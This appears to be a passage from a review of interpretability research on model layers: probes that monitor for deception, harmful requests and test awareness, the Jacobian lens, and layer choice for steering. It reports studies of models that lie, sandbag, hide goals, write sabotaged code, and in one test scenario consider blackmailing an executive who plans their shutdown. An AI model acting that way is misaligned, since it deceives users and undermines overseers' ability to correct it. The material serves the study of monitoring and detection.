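Bogdan's evidence for both accounts is correlational, so the dip for the current relation and the rise for earlier text could coincide without either causing the other.

Some of Bogdan's results fit poorly with the revision account. The texts with two peaks were only a few words long, so they had almost no wider context that could change their meaning, though the model might still go through the same steps when there is nothing to revise. He also found that placing about 100 words of filler before a short text had almost no effect on the probes' accuracy. But the filler was unrelated to the objects, so it gave no grounds for reinterpreting them.

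A model's design can also be a simpler cause of alternation. In GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, layers that can attend to the whole text alternate with local layers that can attend only to nearby tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that attention sinks in these models became stronger and weaker from layer to layer, perhaps because the local layers often can't attend to the start marker. This finding concerns attention, not generality, and alternating layer types can't explain the zig-zags in Llama 3.3 70B, whose layers all have the same design.

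### Which explanations predict a second peak

Only Bogdan's two proposals predict that performance on a single task will peak twice, and neither has support from interventions.

| Explanation | Peaks on one task | Evidence from interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from the objective | one | a new objective moved the best layers |
| Spare layers | at most one, with a longer decline in deeper networks | added layers lengthened the decline in image classifiers |
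| Mix, compress, refine | one, in the middle | removing massive activations raised entropy, with no test of generality |
| Two hierarchies | two | none |
| Revision using context | two | none |

Training three language models on the same text could distinguish between the explanations that predict one peak. The first model would have 32 layers and an ordinary design, the second would have 32 layers and a design that suppresses massive activations, and the third would have 64 layers and an ordinary design. Researchers would fit probes for several unrelated tasks at every layer and leave the start marker out of any averages.

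If compression makes the middle layers general, their advantage should shrink in the model without massive activations. If the training objective makes them general, the advantage should remain, and training the model further to produce embeddings should move the best layer towards the output. If spare layers determine where the decline starts, it should start at about the same layer number in the 64-layer model, and so at half the relative depth.

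Removing the massive activations from an existing model would take less compute, but the results would be harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues cite work in which disturbing the weights associated with these activations caused performance to collapse, so a probe might fail because the whole model was damaged.

Researchers could test the explanations for a second peak in a model that has one, such as Llama 3.3 70B. They could give it the phrase "a bat and a cave" after a passage about either wildlife or baseball. If the model revises its first interpretation, a probe for whether the bat and the cave are related should give similar results after both passages at the early peak but different results at the later one. Blocking attention from the phrase to the passage in the layers between the peaks should remove that difference.

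The two-hierarchy account predicts that a probe trained on the phrase at the later peak should also work on a word 100 words after the phrase, because the document-wide hierarchy would represent the relation in a similar form at both places. A probe trained at the early peak should fail on that word. The two accounts are compatible, so both predictions could be correct.

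## 2023 to 2026: which layers to read when monitoring a model

Probes that monitor a language model for a behaviour such as lying can fail on examples unlike their training data. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work showed these classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements.

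A probe for lying may be more likely to find what is common to lies about different subjects, such as whales and share trading, if it reads a general layer rather than one specialised for predicting the next word.

One objection is that a layer can represent a concept without the model acting on it. A model processing a novel about a swindler will probably represent deception without deceiving anyone, so a probe for deception may raise a false alarm. The layers that work best for detecting topic and sentiment also may not be the best for detecting deception. Settling this requires training probes on one set of situations, testing them on another, and comparing the results across several layers.

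### How a deception probe works

Natarajan and colleagues used a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. They told Gemma 2 9B to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person and supplied the same factual statement, such as one beginning "The blue whale is the", as its response in both cases. Any difference in the activations must therefore come from the instruction. They left out the last five tokens, which could reveal whether the statement was true, and trained a linear probe on the activations for the remaining tokens to give a high score after the deceptive instruction and a low score after the honest one.

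The test used ten datasets of the model's own responses in situations where it might lie. In some it played a company spokesperson, and in others it had a reason to deliberately do badly on a test, which is called sandbagging. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

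A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable monitor. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 90% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 responses, it flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so about 92% of the responses it flags are honest.

### Training data mattered more than the layer

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, tokens and layers, then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. They repeated the analysis on a larger model.

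| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The layer's small share depends on the range of layers compared. In Gemma, the researchers compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, at relative depths of about 0.5 to 0.75. Including layer 2 or layer 41 might have made the choice of layer look much more important.

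They used layer 20 for the remaining tests. The probe built from the generic pair of instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 over the ten datasets, and the best single alternative had 0.721. When they chose the best probe for a specific kind of deception for each dataset, the average was 0.797, though they used the test results to choose. The largest gain was on a dataset of lies told under pressure, where the generic probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and a probe built from instructions about such lies scored 0.697. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and gave an answer labeled truthful in the dataset. The generic probe flagged it as deceptive, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would have lied.

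Probes at layer 20 can separate honest from deceptive responses much better than the original probes did. When the researchers trained probes on part of each test dataset and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some of that performance probably comes from quirks of each dataset. Still, the original probes failed because they had learned an unsuitable direction, and moving them to another layer might not have helped.

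In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) reached a similar conclusion without changing the layer or the training examples. They trained probes at layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, on role-playing scenarios in which the model could lie. They then split the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and restricted the probe to some of the first 100.

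| What the probe could use | Reporting on insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All of the activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

For the middle row, a language model described what each component seemed to represent and rated how well it would transfer to other kinds of deception. This needed no data from the new situations. The bottom row shows what a better way of choosing components could achieve. On a third dataset, where the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, the choice of components made little difference.

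The ordinary probe relied most on components that did not transfer. A single layer can therefore contain some directions that are useful in new situations and others that are tied to the training examples. Calling a layer general means that a probe could read general features there, but a probe trained on narrow data may still pick the wrong directions.

### Reading several layers at once

A probe can also read several layers instead of one. The probes in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) read six layers, spaced evenly between relative depths of 0.3 and 0.9. The researchers trained them on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. In half of the transcripts, an assistant makes a statement that it has reason to believe is false. Most transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply.

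The researchers tested the probes on AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of environments where an agent does an ordinary task and, in some runs, also follows an instruction to do something the user didn't ask for. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". Their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions as text.

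The difference was larger at a strict threshold that kept false alarms at 1%. One type of probe then flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of Qwen3.5-397B's unauthorised steps than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, another large open model. The probes kept improving as the training data grew from 3,000 transcripts to the full set.

Four probe designs performed similarly on two of the three largest models. On the third, Kimi K3, designs that combined information across layers and tokens scored 0.98, while an average of separate linear probes scored 0.89. The better designs also read more tokens, so the difference can't be attributed to the layers alone. The comparison also doesn't show which of the six layers contributed most.

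The same probes could detect some lies that the text doesn't reveal. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on eight models trained to deny their hidden goals. For five of the eight, the probes distinguished these false denials from true denials of goals the models didn't have with an AUROC above 0.9. One model had learned to promote a particular company to business customers only. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers but 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free users. If so, a probe at any layer can miss a goal that the current conversation doesn't activate.

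Natarajan and colleagues concluded that organisations should use separate probes for the kinds of deception that concern them, because no single probe worked well everywhere. The later results suggest that one probe can cover many kinds if its training data also covers them, though the two studies also used different models, probes and tests. Neither study compared layers across a whole network, so the evidence that training data matters more than the layer applies only to choosing among middle and late layers.

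### Layers for detecting harmful requests

Probes can also detect harmful user requests. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained five types of probe on four language models and chose between two layers in each model. They judged the layers by F1, which is high only if a probe catches most harmful requests and most of the requests it flags are harmful.

| Model | Relative depths compared | Better depth | Linear probe's F1, validation | Linear probe's F1, test |
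|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52, 0.65 | 0.52 | 97.8 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.67, 0.83 | 0.67 | 95.8 | 85.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.67, 0.83 | 0.67 | 97.4 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57, 0.71 | 0.57 | 95.1 | 83.2 |

The earlier layer was better for all five probe types in all four models. This agrees with the idea that useful information becomes harder to read towards the output, but testing only two layers per model can't show where it is easiest to read. The validation requests came from the training set, and the scores fell by 10 to 12 points on the separate test set. A layer that scores best on such validation data may not score best on requests from another source.

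Changing the dataset lowers scores further. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, studied diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps. For one of these models, they trained a linear probe on the dataset Oldfield and colleagues had used. The probe scored 87.6 on that dataset's test set and 67.8 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations. A probe trained on ToxicChat scored 77.2 there. About half the 20-point fall therefore seems to come from ToxicChat being harder, and the other half from training on different data. More complex probes also lost accuracy on the new datasets.

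### Evaluation awareness: a hard case

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better during tests, so researchers want to know when a model represents this distinction. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) looked for it in 11 models. At each layer, Manek separately averaged the activations for prompts with the answer "evaluation" and prompts with the answer "deployment", and used the difference between the averages as the direction of a probe. Manek tested the probes on 400 prompts from another dataset and also asked each model directly whether these prompts came from a test.

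| Model | Best relative depth | Probe's AUROC | Accuracy when asked (chance = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.96 | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.97 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.02 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.03 | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.98 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.59 | 51% |

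In both families, the best layer was near the output in some of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest. Two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, had their best layers at a relative depth of about 0.4. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the difference more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available from the start.

The method makes surface cues a more likely explanation for the early peaks. Qwen2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.02 is layer 1. Manek recorded the activations before each layer's attention step. No information has passed between tokens at that point, so averaging the activations over the prompt can only reveal which tokens it contains, not their order or what they mean together.

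The probe's direction has the same limitation, because Manek calculated it from the activations of the answer token, such as "A" or "B". Before the first attention step, these activations encode only the answer letter. The direction therefore can't represent awareness of being tested, and an AUROC of 0.75 must reflect differences in vocabulary between the two kinds of prompt. In the 32B model, the best layer was layer 2 of 64, after a single layer of processing.

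Selecting the best of dozens of layers on the same 400 prompts also makes the result depend heavily on chance. The standard error of each AUROC is about 0.025. If an early layer and a late layer score almost the same, a small random difference can determine which one is reported as the peak.

Manek checked whether the models had memorised the test questions and found no sign of it, but this doesn't rule out surface cues. A simple control would be a classifier trained only on word counts. If it also reached 0.75, the probe would have no advantage over it. Researchers could also rewrite the prompts so that tests and real requests use the same words. A monitor that depends on vocabulary will probably fail on a new test with different wording, however early it can detect the signal.

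The table also shows that a probe can read information that a model fails to report when asked. The 1.5B and 3B Qwen models had the highest probe AUROCs in their family but answered the direct question no better than chance. Different wording might have produced better answers, but the evidence so far fits the case against relying only on what a probe can read.

### The Jacobian lens

In the July 2026 study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic looked for concepts that a model can put into words and use in its reasoning. The study takes its main idea from global workspace theory, according to which many specialised processes in the human brain run unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that other processes can use. The researchers asked whether some representations in Claude models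 have a similar function, and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

They developed a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. In this case, the input is a token's vector *h* at some layer, and the output is the final vector of the same token or a later one. The researchers averaged these tables over token positions and 1,000 texts:

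*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

They then turned the result into words with the model's unembedding matrix *U*:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*J* *h*))

The logit lens is the special case where *J* leaves the vector unchanged. It assumes that a middle layer uses the same format as the last layer, while the Jacobian lens corrects for differences between them. Averaging over many texts shows what a vector generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, rather than its effect in one sentence.

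Each token in the vocabulary has its own lens direction at every layer. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The method works only for concepts that match a single token, so it probably misses part of what the model can express.

### A band of intermediate layers

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the network. From a relative depth of about 0.38 to 0.92, it showed concepts that often persisted from one token to the next. After that, it mainly showed the word the model was about to produce. The same concepts stayed readable in one continuous band covering more than half of the network, which fits a single hump better than alternation. However, the researchers sampled only 25 layers and could have missed a short dip.

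Something changes in the model at the start of the band, so the start is not only the depth where the lens begins to work. The researchers tested this without the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors, gradually changed the proportions, and measured whether the resulting activations were closer to those for one country or the other. In early layers, the activations shifted gradually with the blend. From a depth of about 0.38 onwards, they stayed close to those for one country and then switched abruptly to those for the other.

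### Tests of report, control and reasoning

The researchers changed concepts by swapping the strengths of two lens directions and leaving everything else in the activations alone.

| Task | Swap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the sport you are thinking of | soccer → rugby | in tests with 14 categories, the new item reached the top five answers in 88% of trials |
| Say how many legs an animal that spins webs has | spider → ant | the answer changed from 8 to 6; similar swaps worked in 70% of 50 questions |
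| Give a country's capital, language or continent | France → China | in tests with 16 kinds of question, the matching answer came first in 76 of 192 trials |
| Continue a Spanish text | Spanish → French | the model continued in Spanish |

Models could also control these concepts to some extent. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Concepts a model was told to ignore appeared less often than those it was told to think about, but more often than those that weren't mentioned.

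One experiment tested ordinary probes on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as the spider question. The researchers built each probe by averaging activations over prompts that imply the unspoken concept. Only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance lay along lens directions. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. Swapping the remainder while holding the concept's lens directions at their original values worked in only 6%. A probe can therefore read a concept accurately from a part of the activations that has little effect on the model's reasoning.

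Whether a model acts on a concept depends on the task as well as the layer, so even a concept that appears in the lens may not affect the current task. "Spanish" appeared about equally often when the model continued a Spanish text and when it named the text's language. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named a different language and gave a different answer when asked for a famous author who wrote in the text's language, but it still continued the text in Spanish.

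### What fails when the concepts are removed

To see what else depends on these directions, the researchers removed the ten most active ones at each token over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, so that they wouldn't mistake the loss of an answer word for a failure of reasoning. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

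Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results. The model's descriptions of experience also became more mechanical, whether it was describing itself or an imagined person.

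The researchers then looked at the attention heads that copy lens directions from one token to another. When they turned off the 1% of heads that did this most selectively, the model's success rate at reporting a concept they had inserted fell from 54% to 9%. Turning off random heads from the same layers did not lower it. Many parts of the model seem to share these concepts, as the workspace comparison suggests. The comparison with the brain is incomplete, since a transformer passes information forward through its layers without the feedback loops that the theory describes.

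### Using the lens to check a model's behaviour

The study also offers better evidence about evaluation awareness than the early-layer probes. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. As the model read the emails, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens along with "leverage" and "threat". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

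The researchers then removed the directions for words related to testing from the band of intermediate layers. The model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The representation of being tested therefore affected behaviour in this case, but it was not the only reason for the good behaviour, since the model still refused in 93% of runs, often on ethical grounds.

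Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model that had learned to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the words "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the lens output at the start of its response, but they didn't appear for an unmodified model. These cases are encouraging, but we can't tell from a few chosen examples how often such words would appear during harmless work, such as helping a novelist, where "secretly" might come up many times a day.

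The band from 0.38 to 0.92 includes most of the layers that the deception probes used. It gives a reason to start there and to distrust a signal that is readable only in the first few layers. But it covers more than half of the network, so choosing a layer within it still requires testing.

### Choosing a layer by its worst result

To choose a layer, the following procedure compares monitors by their weakest result on unfamiliar data rather than their average, because an average can hide a complete failure on one kind of case.

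1. Collect several datasets of the behaviour from different sources, with harmless examples that look similar, such as fiction about lying. Set one dataset aside for the end.
2. At every layer, or every few layers, train a probe on all the remaining datasets except one and test it on that one. Repeat until each dataset has been the test once.
3. Record each layer's lowest score and choose the layer where this is highest. If several layers are close, prefer one whose neighbours also do well.
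4. Compare the result with a classifier that sees only word counts, and with a probe that reads several layers.
5. Test the chosen probe once on the dataset set aside at the start, including its false alarms at the threshold intended for use.

These invented AUROCs show how the rule can change the choice. The second column is for new examples from the training sources, and the next three are for datasets left out of training.

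| Relative depth | Familiar sources | Dataset A | Dataset B | Dataset C | Average of A–C | Worst of A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The probe on the layer at 0.7 does best on familiar data and on average, but it is not much better than guessing on dataset C, so the layer at 0.5 is the safer choice. With 200 deceptive and 200 honest responses in dataset C, the gap of 0.12 between the two layers is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 of each, the same gap would be about one standard error.

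If probes at every layer do badly on the same dataset, results so far suggest adding more varied training data before searching for a better layer. The procedure is only for choosing a layer to read, because the layer where a probe works best is often not the best one to steer.

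## 2023 to 2026: which layers to change when steering a model

Most steering experiments use mean-difference steering. Researchers collect pairs of texts that are alike except that only one shows the behaviour, and run both through the model. At a chosen layer, they subtract the activations for the text without the behaviour from those for the text with it, then average over all *N* pairs:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ (*a*ᵢ⁺ − *a*ᵢ⁻)

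If two pairs differ by (2, −1) and (2, 1), the average is (2, 0). The second number varies from pair to pair and cancels out, while the consistent difference remains. As the model writes, the researchers add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*

A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away. Every later layer then processes the changed residual stream, so the choice of layer affects both what the vector contains and what happens to it afterwards.

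### Middle layers, by trial

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made each steering vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They chose the layer by tuning and wrote that steering works best at the middle layers. But when they tried a vector for weddings at different layers of GPT-2 XL, it already worked at the first layer and worked best at layer 6 of 48, a relative depth of about 0.13. At layer 6, more than 90% of the continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

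In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged activation differences over hundreds of pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended with different answer letters. The researchers tried steering at each layer in turn for seven behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and corrigibility (accepting correction). The best layer was 13 of 32 in the smaller of two Llama 2 models and usually 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger, or 0.35 to 0.41 of the way through the network. In the larger model, steering raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 but barely changed that of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

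*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes a similar search, which selected layer 13 in the smaller Llama 2 model and layer 21 of 40 in a Qwen model. It suggests that steering works best where a layer's level of abstraction matches the concept's. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) likewise attributes the success of middle-to-deep layers to abstract features. Both papers chose their layers by trial and did not test this explanation.

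Searches of this kind can also confound a layer's position with the strength of the steering. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering failed at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. The activations there were about 2.5 times as large as at layer 22, so the same coefficients steered the model about 2.5 times as strongly and made the text incoherent. A fair comparison has to adjust the strength at each layer.

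### Reading and steering in three models

Some researchers steer at the layer where a probe reads the concept best, rather than searching for the layer where steering works best. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* tests this approach in three models that process text, sound and images, using emotion as the concept. The study used 375 samples covering five emotions. To make a steering vector for each layer, the researchers computed the mean difference between emotional and neutral samples, removed the two directions along which all samples varied most, and scaled the result to 12% of the length of the current activations. A separate classifier then judged the emotion of the model's text. As a control, they repeated each test with a random direction of the same length.

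Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and its probes did best at layer 27. The table shows how much steering towards joy raised the classifier's probability of joy.

| Layers steered | Change in joy | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

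The study's main claim is that steering in the right zone is about 26 times stronger than steering at the probe-best layer. That figure divides 0.549, the effect of four injections, by 0.021, the effect of one. Comparing layer 18 with layer 27 gives a ratio of about seven, and the interval for layer 18 includes zero. Neither ratio is reliable, because the effect at layer 27 is close to zero. If it had been 0.01 instead of 0.02, both ratios would have doubled.

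A larger experiment gives better evidence that the gap exists. The researchers steered each of the 28 layers separately and generated 16,800 texts. The effect was close to zero in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. It peaked at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040). Layer 27 is the last layer, so a vector added to its output can affect only the choice of the next word.

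They repeated the comparison in two other models.

| Model | Layers | Probe-best layer (relative depth) | Steer-best layer (relative depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) |

The study calls the band from 0.48 to 0.74 an architectural invariant, but three models are too few to establish that. The chance that three random depths all fall within some band of width *w* is 3*w*² − 2*w*³, or about one in six for a width of 0.26. MiniCPM-o adds little support, because injecting joy at four of its layers had no detectable effect (+0.022, interval −0.064 to +0.122). Its best layer for steering may be barely better than the others.

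Probe accuracy was of some use as a guide. The researchers had decided in advance to count reading and steering as separate if their two curves had a correlation below 0.30 or peaked at least five layers apart. In all three models the peaks were at least five layers apart, but the correlations were between 0.36 and 0.55. Layers that were easier to read thus tended to be somewhat easier to steer, although the best layer for reading was not the best for steering.

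### Two conditions for steering

The researchers propose that steering a layer works when the concept is already readable there and enough layers remain to act on it. Their formula multiplies the two:

steering effect at layer *L* ∝ max(0, probe accuracy at *L* − θ) × max(0, last layer − *L* − τ)

Here a layer's probe accuracy must exceed θ, and more than τ layers must remain after it. Suppose a model's last layer is 27, θ is 0.54 and τ is 0. With invented probe accuracies of 0.60 at layer 14, 0.75 at layer 20 and 0.80 at layer 26, the products of the two margins are 0.78, 1.47 and 0.26. Layer 20 has the highest product because it balances the two conditions.

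With the best settings for each model, the formula correctly put Qwen's peak at layer 20 and put Phi-4's at layer 16, one layer too late. For MiniCPM-o it predicted layer 10, but the measured peak was layer 19. The two successes are weak evidence because the researchers adjusted two numbers per model to match one peak. The settings also differed greatly between the two models. With Phi-4's τ of 14, steering would require more than 14 remaining layers, while in Qwen one would be enough. The nine-layer error is more informative because no setting they tried could remove it. In MiniCPM-o, emotion was readable early, with many layers remaining, yet steering worked best much later.

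Logit lens results for Qwen suggest a related explanation. Steering worked best at about layer 19, probes came close to their best accuracy at layer 20, and the word for the emotion typically entered the model's top 50 candidates at layer 23. The researchers infer that steering works while a representation is stable but the output word is not yet settled. The order of these layers in one model fits that explanation, but the researchers did not test whether changing the layer where the word is settled also changes the best layer for steering.

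### The gap varies between models

The distance between the best layers for reading and steering varies. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports results for two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. In Whisper, probes for the speaker's sex or gender performed best at layer 9, while steering along that direction helped most at layer 23. Probe performance and steering benefit had almost no correlation across layers (0.004). In HuBERT, probes for the speaker's age performed best at layer 13 and steering helped most at layer 12, with a correlation of 0.64.

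Sometimes probes can't help choose which layer to change because they do equally well at every layer. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full activations of Chameleon-7B scored 100% at all 32 layers, while the causal effect was concentrated at layer 5. That layer is also far outside the band from 0.48 to 0.74 of the network's depth.

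*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared two diffusion language models with the same architecture but different training losses. In MDLM, probes peaked at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In SEDD, probes and steering both worked best at the same layers, and steering layers 8 to 10 shifted the output by 90.8 percentage points, compared with 38.8 for layers 5 to 7. The best layers to steer therefore depend partly on what a network learns.

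A probe can also succeed by using features that don't affect behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed features that both a probe and the model's output depended on. This changed the model's answers much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used. The result agrees with the workspace experiments, where the part of a probe direction that carried most of its variance had little influence on reasoning.

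### Late layers for one-word answers

Steering can also work best near the output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", and measured how often the logit lens already gave the right answer at each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the logit lens was never right in layers 0 to 15, and its accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

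Steering followed the same pattern. Across the 26 layers, the correlation between logit-lens accuracy and the effect of steering was between 0.72 and 0.87 for the five types of question. Both tend to increase with depth, but a correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for depth. Adding a vector to steer answers from "London" towards "Paris" worked at layer 22 but had no effect at the middle layer. A small non-linear probe could recover more than 70% of the answers at layer 15, so the information was present by then, but in a form that the added vector could not affect.

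These results conflict with the idea that steering stops working once the model's next word is determined. The results probably differ because the vectors contain different information and are used for different tasks. Billa's vectors come from prompts that are about to produce a particular token, so adding them at a late layer can directly raise that token's probability. The emotion vectors are averages over whole samples and are used to change the tone of a passage of up to 80 tokens. In Billa's test of a small Llama model, steering at the middle layer could change refusal, which also shapes a whole response.

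### Predicting the layer from training examples

Testing every layer at several strengths takes many runs, so two methods try to choose a layer using only the examples that produced the steering vector.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, measure how well the examples with and without the behaviour separate along the steering direction. They project each example onto this direction and compute:

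*d′* = distance between the two averages / √(average of the two variances)

If the averages are 2 units apart and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.65, *d′* is about 3.1. Unlike probe accuracy, *d′* can keep rising after the groups are perfectly separable, so we can use it to rank layers where probe accuracy is the same.

The experiments covered five behaviours in three models, using layers 10 to 31. A full search took 110 runs for each behaviour in each model. On multiple-choice questions, steering only at the layer with the highest *d′* took 5 runs and achieved a median of 83% of the best possible gain. Testing the three layers with the highest *d′* took 15 runs and achieved 97%.

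For longer texts, the result depended on how the researchers built the vector.

| Activations used for the vector | Share of best gain, top layer | Share of best gain, best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Despite these medians, the method sometimes chose a poor layer. On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.48 when steered at the layer with the highest *d′* and 0.80 when steered at the best layer. For sycophancy, steering at the selected layer did worse than no steering. Hundia and colleagues left out the first ten layers because earlier work had found them hard to steer, and this made the choice easier. They also did not compare choosing by *d′* with always using a fixed middle layer.

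Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, favour nearly the opposite property. They treat the difference within each pair as a point and score a layer by the length of the shortest network joining all the points. For example, points at 0, 1 and 4 on a line give a score of 4. If the differences vary more while their average stays the same, this score rises and separability falls.

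The TopoSteer tests covered five models and six personality traits, with one, two or three steered layers. The main comparison was with LayerNavigator, an earlier method that combines separability with how consistently the pairs point in the same direction. A variant of TopoSteer that first scales every difference to the same length did better than LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, worse in four and equally well in one. The original score did better in seven and worse in seven. This weakens the rationale for TopoSteer, which is that the lengths of the differences carry information that LayerNavigator ignores.

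The gains also came mainly from one model. With three steered layers, the scaled variant raised the average probability of the intended answer in Qwen2.5-3B from 64.3% to 79.7%, while LayerNavigator reached 66.2%. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, every method stayed within about two points of the unsteered model. For conscientiousness in Qwen2.5-3B, LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23 and scored 51.6%, while TopoSteer selected the last three layers, 33 to 35, and scored 84.9%. These scores again measure the probability of a one-word answer, for which steering late layers can be effective.

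Hundia and colleagues had success choosing layers by separability, but in the TopoSteer tests, choosing three layers by separability alone lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score to 56.4%, below its unsteered level. Methods that select layers for opposite properties can both find good ones, so neither method's success yet explains why a layer is steerable.

### A different set of layers for each input

The best layers can also differ between inputs for the same behaviour. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) measured how much choosing layers separately for each question could help. They tried all 4,960 sets of three layers in two 32-layer models and used the correct answers to pick the best set. A deployed system can't do this, so they trained a small network to rank the layers from the prompt alone. A second classifier predicts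 which answer to push towards, and the system adds layers one at a time until another would no longer help.

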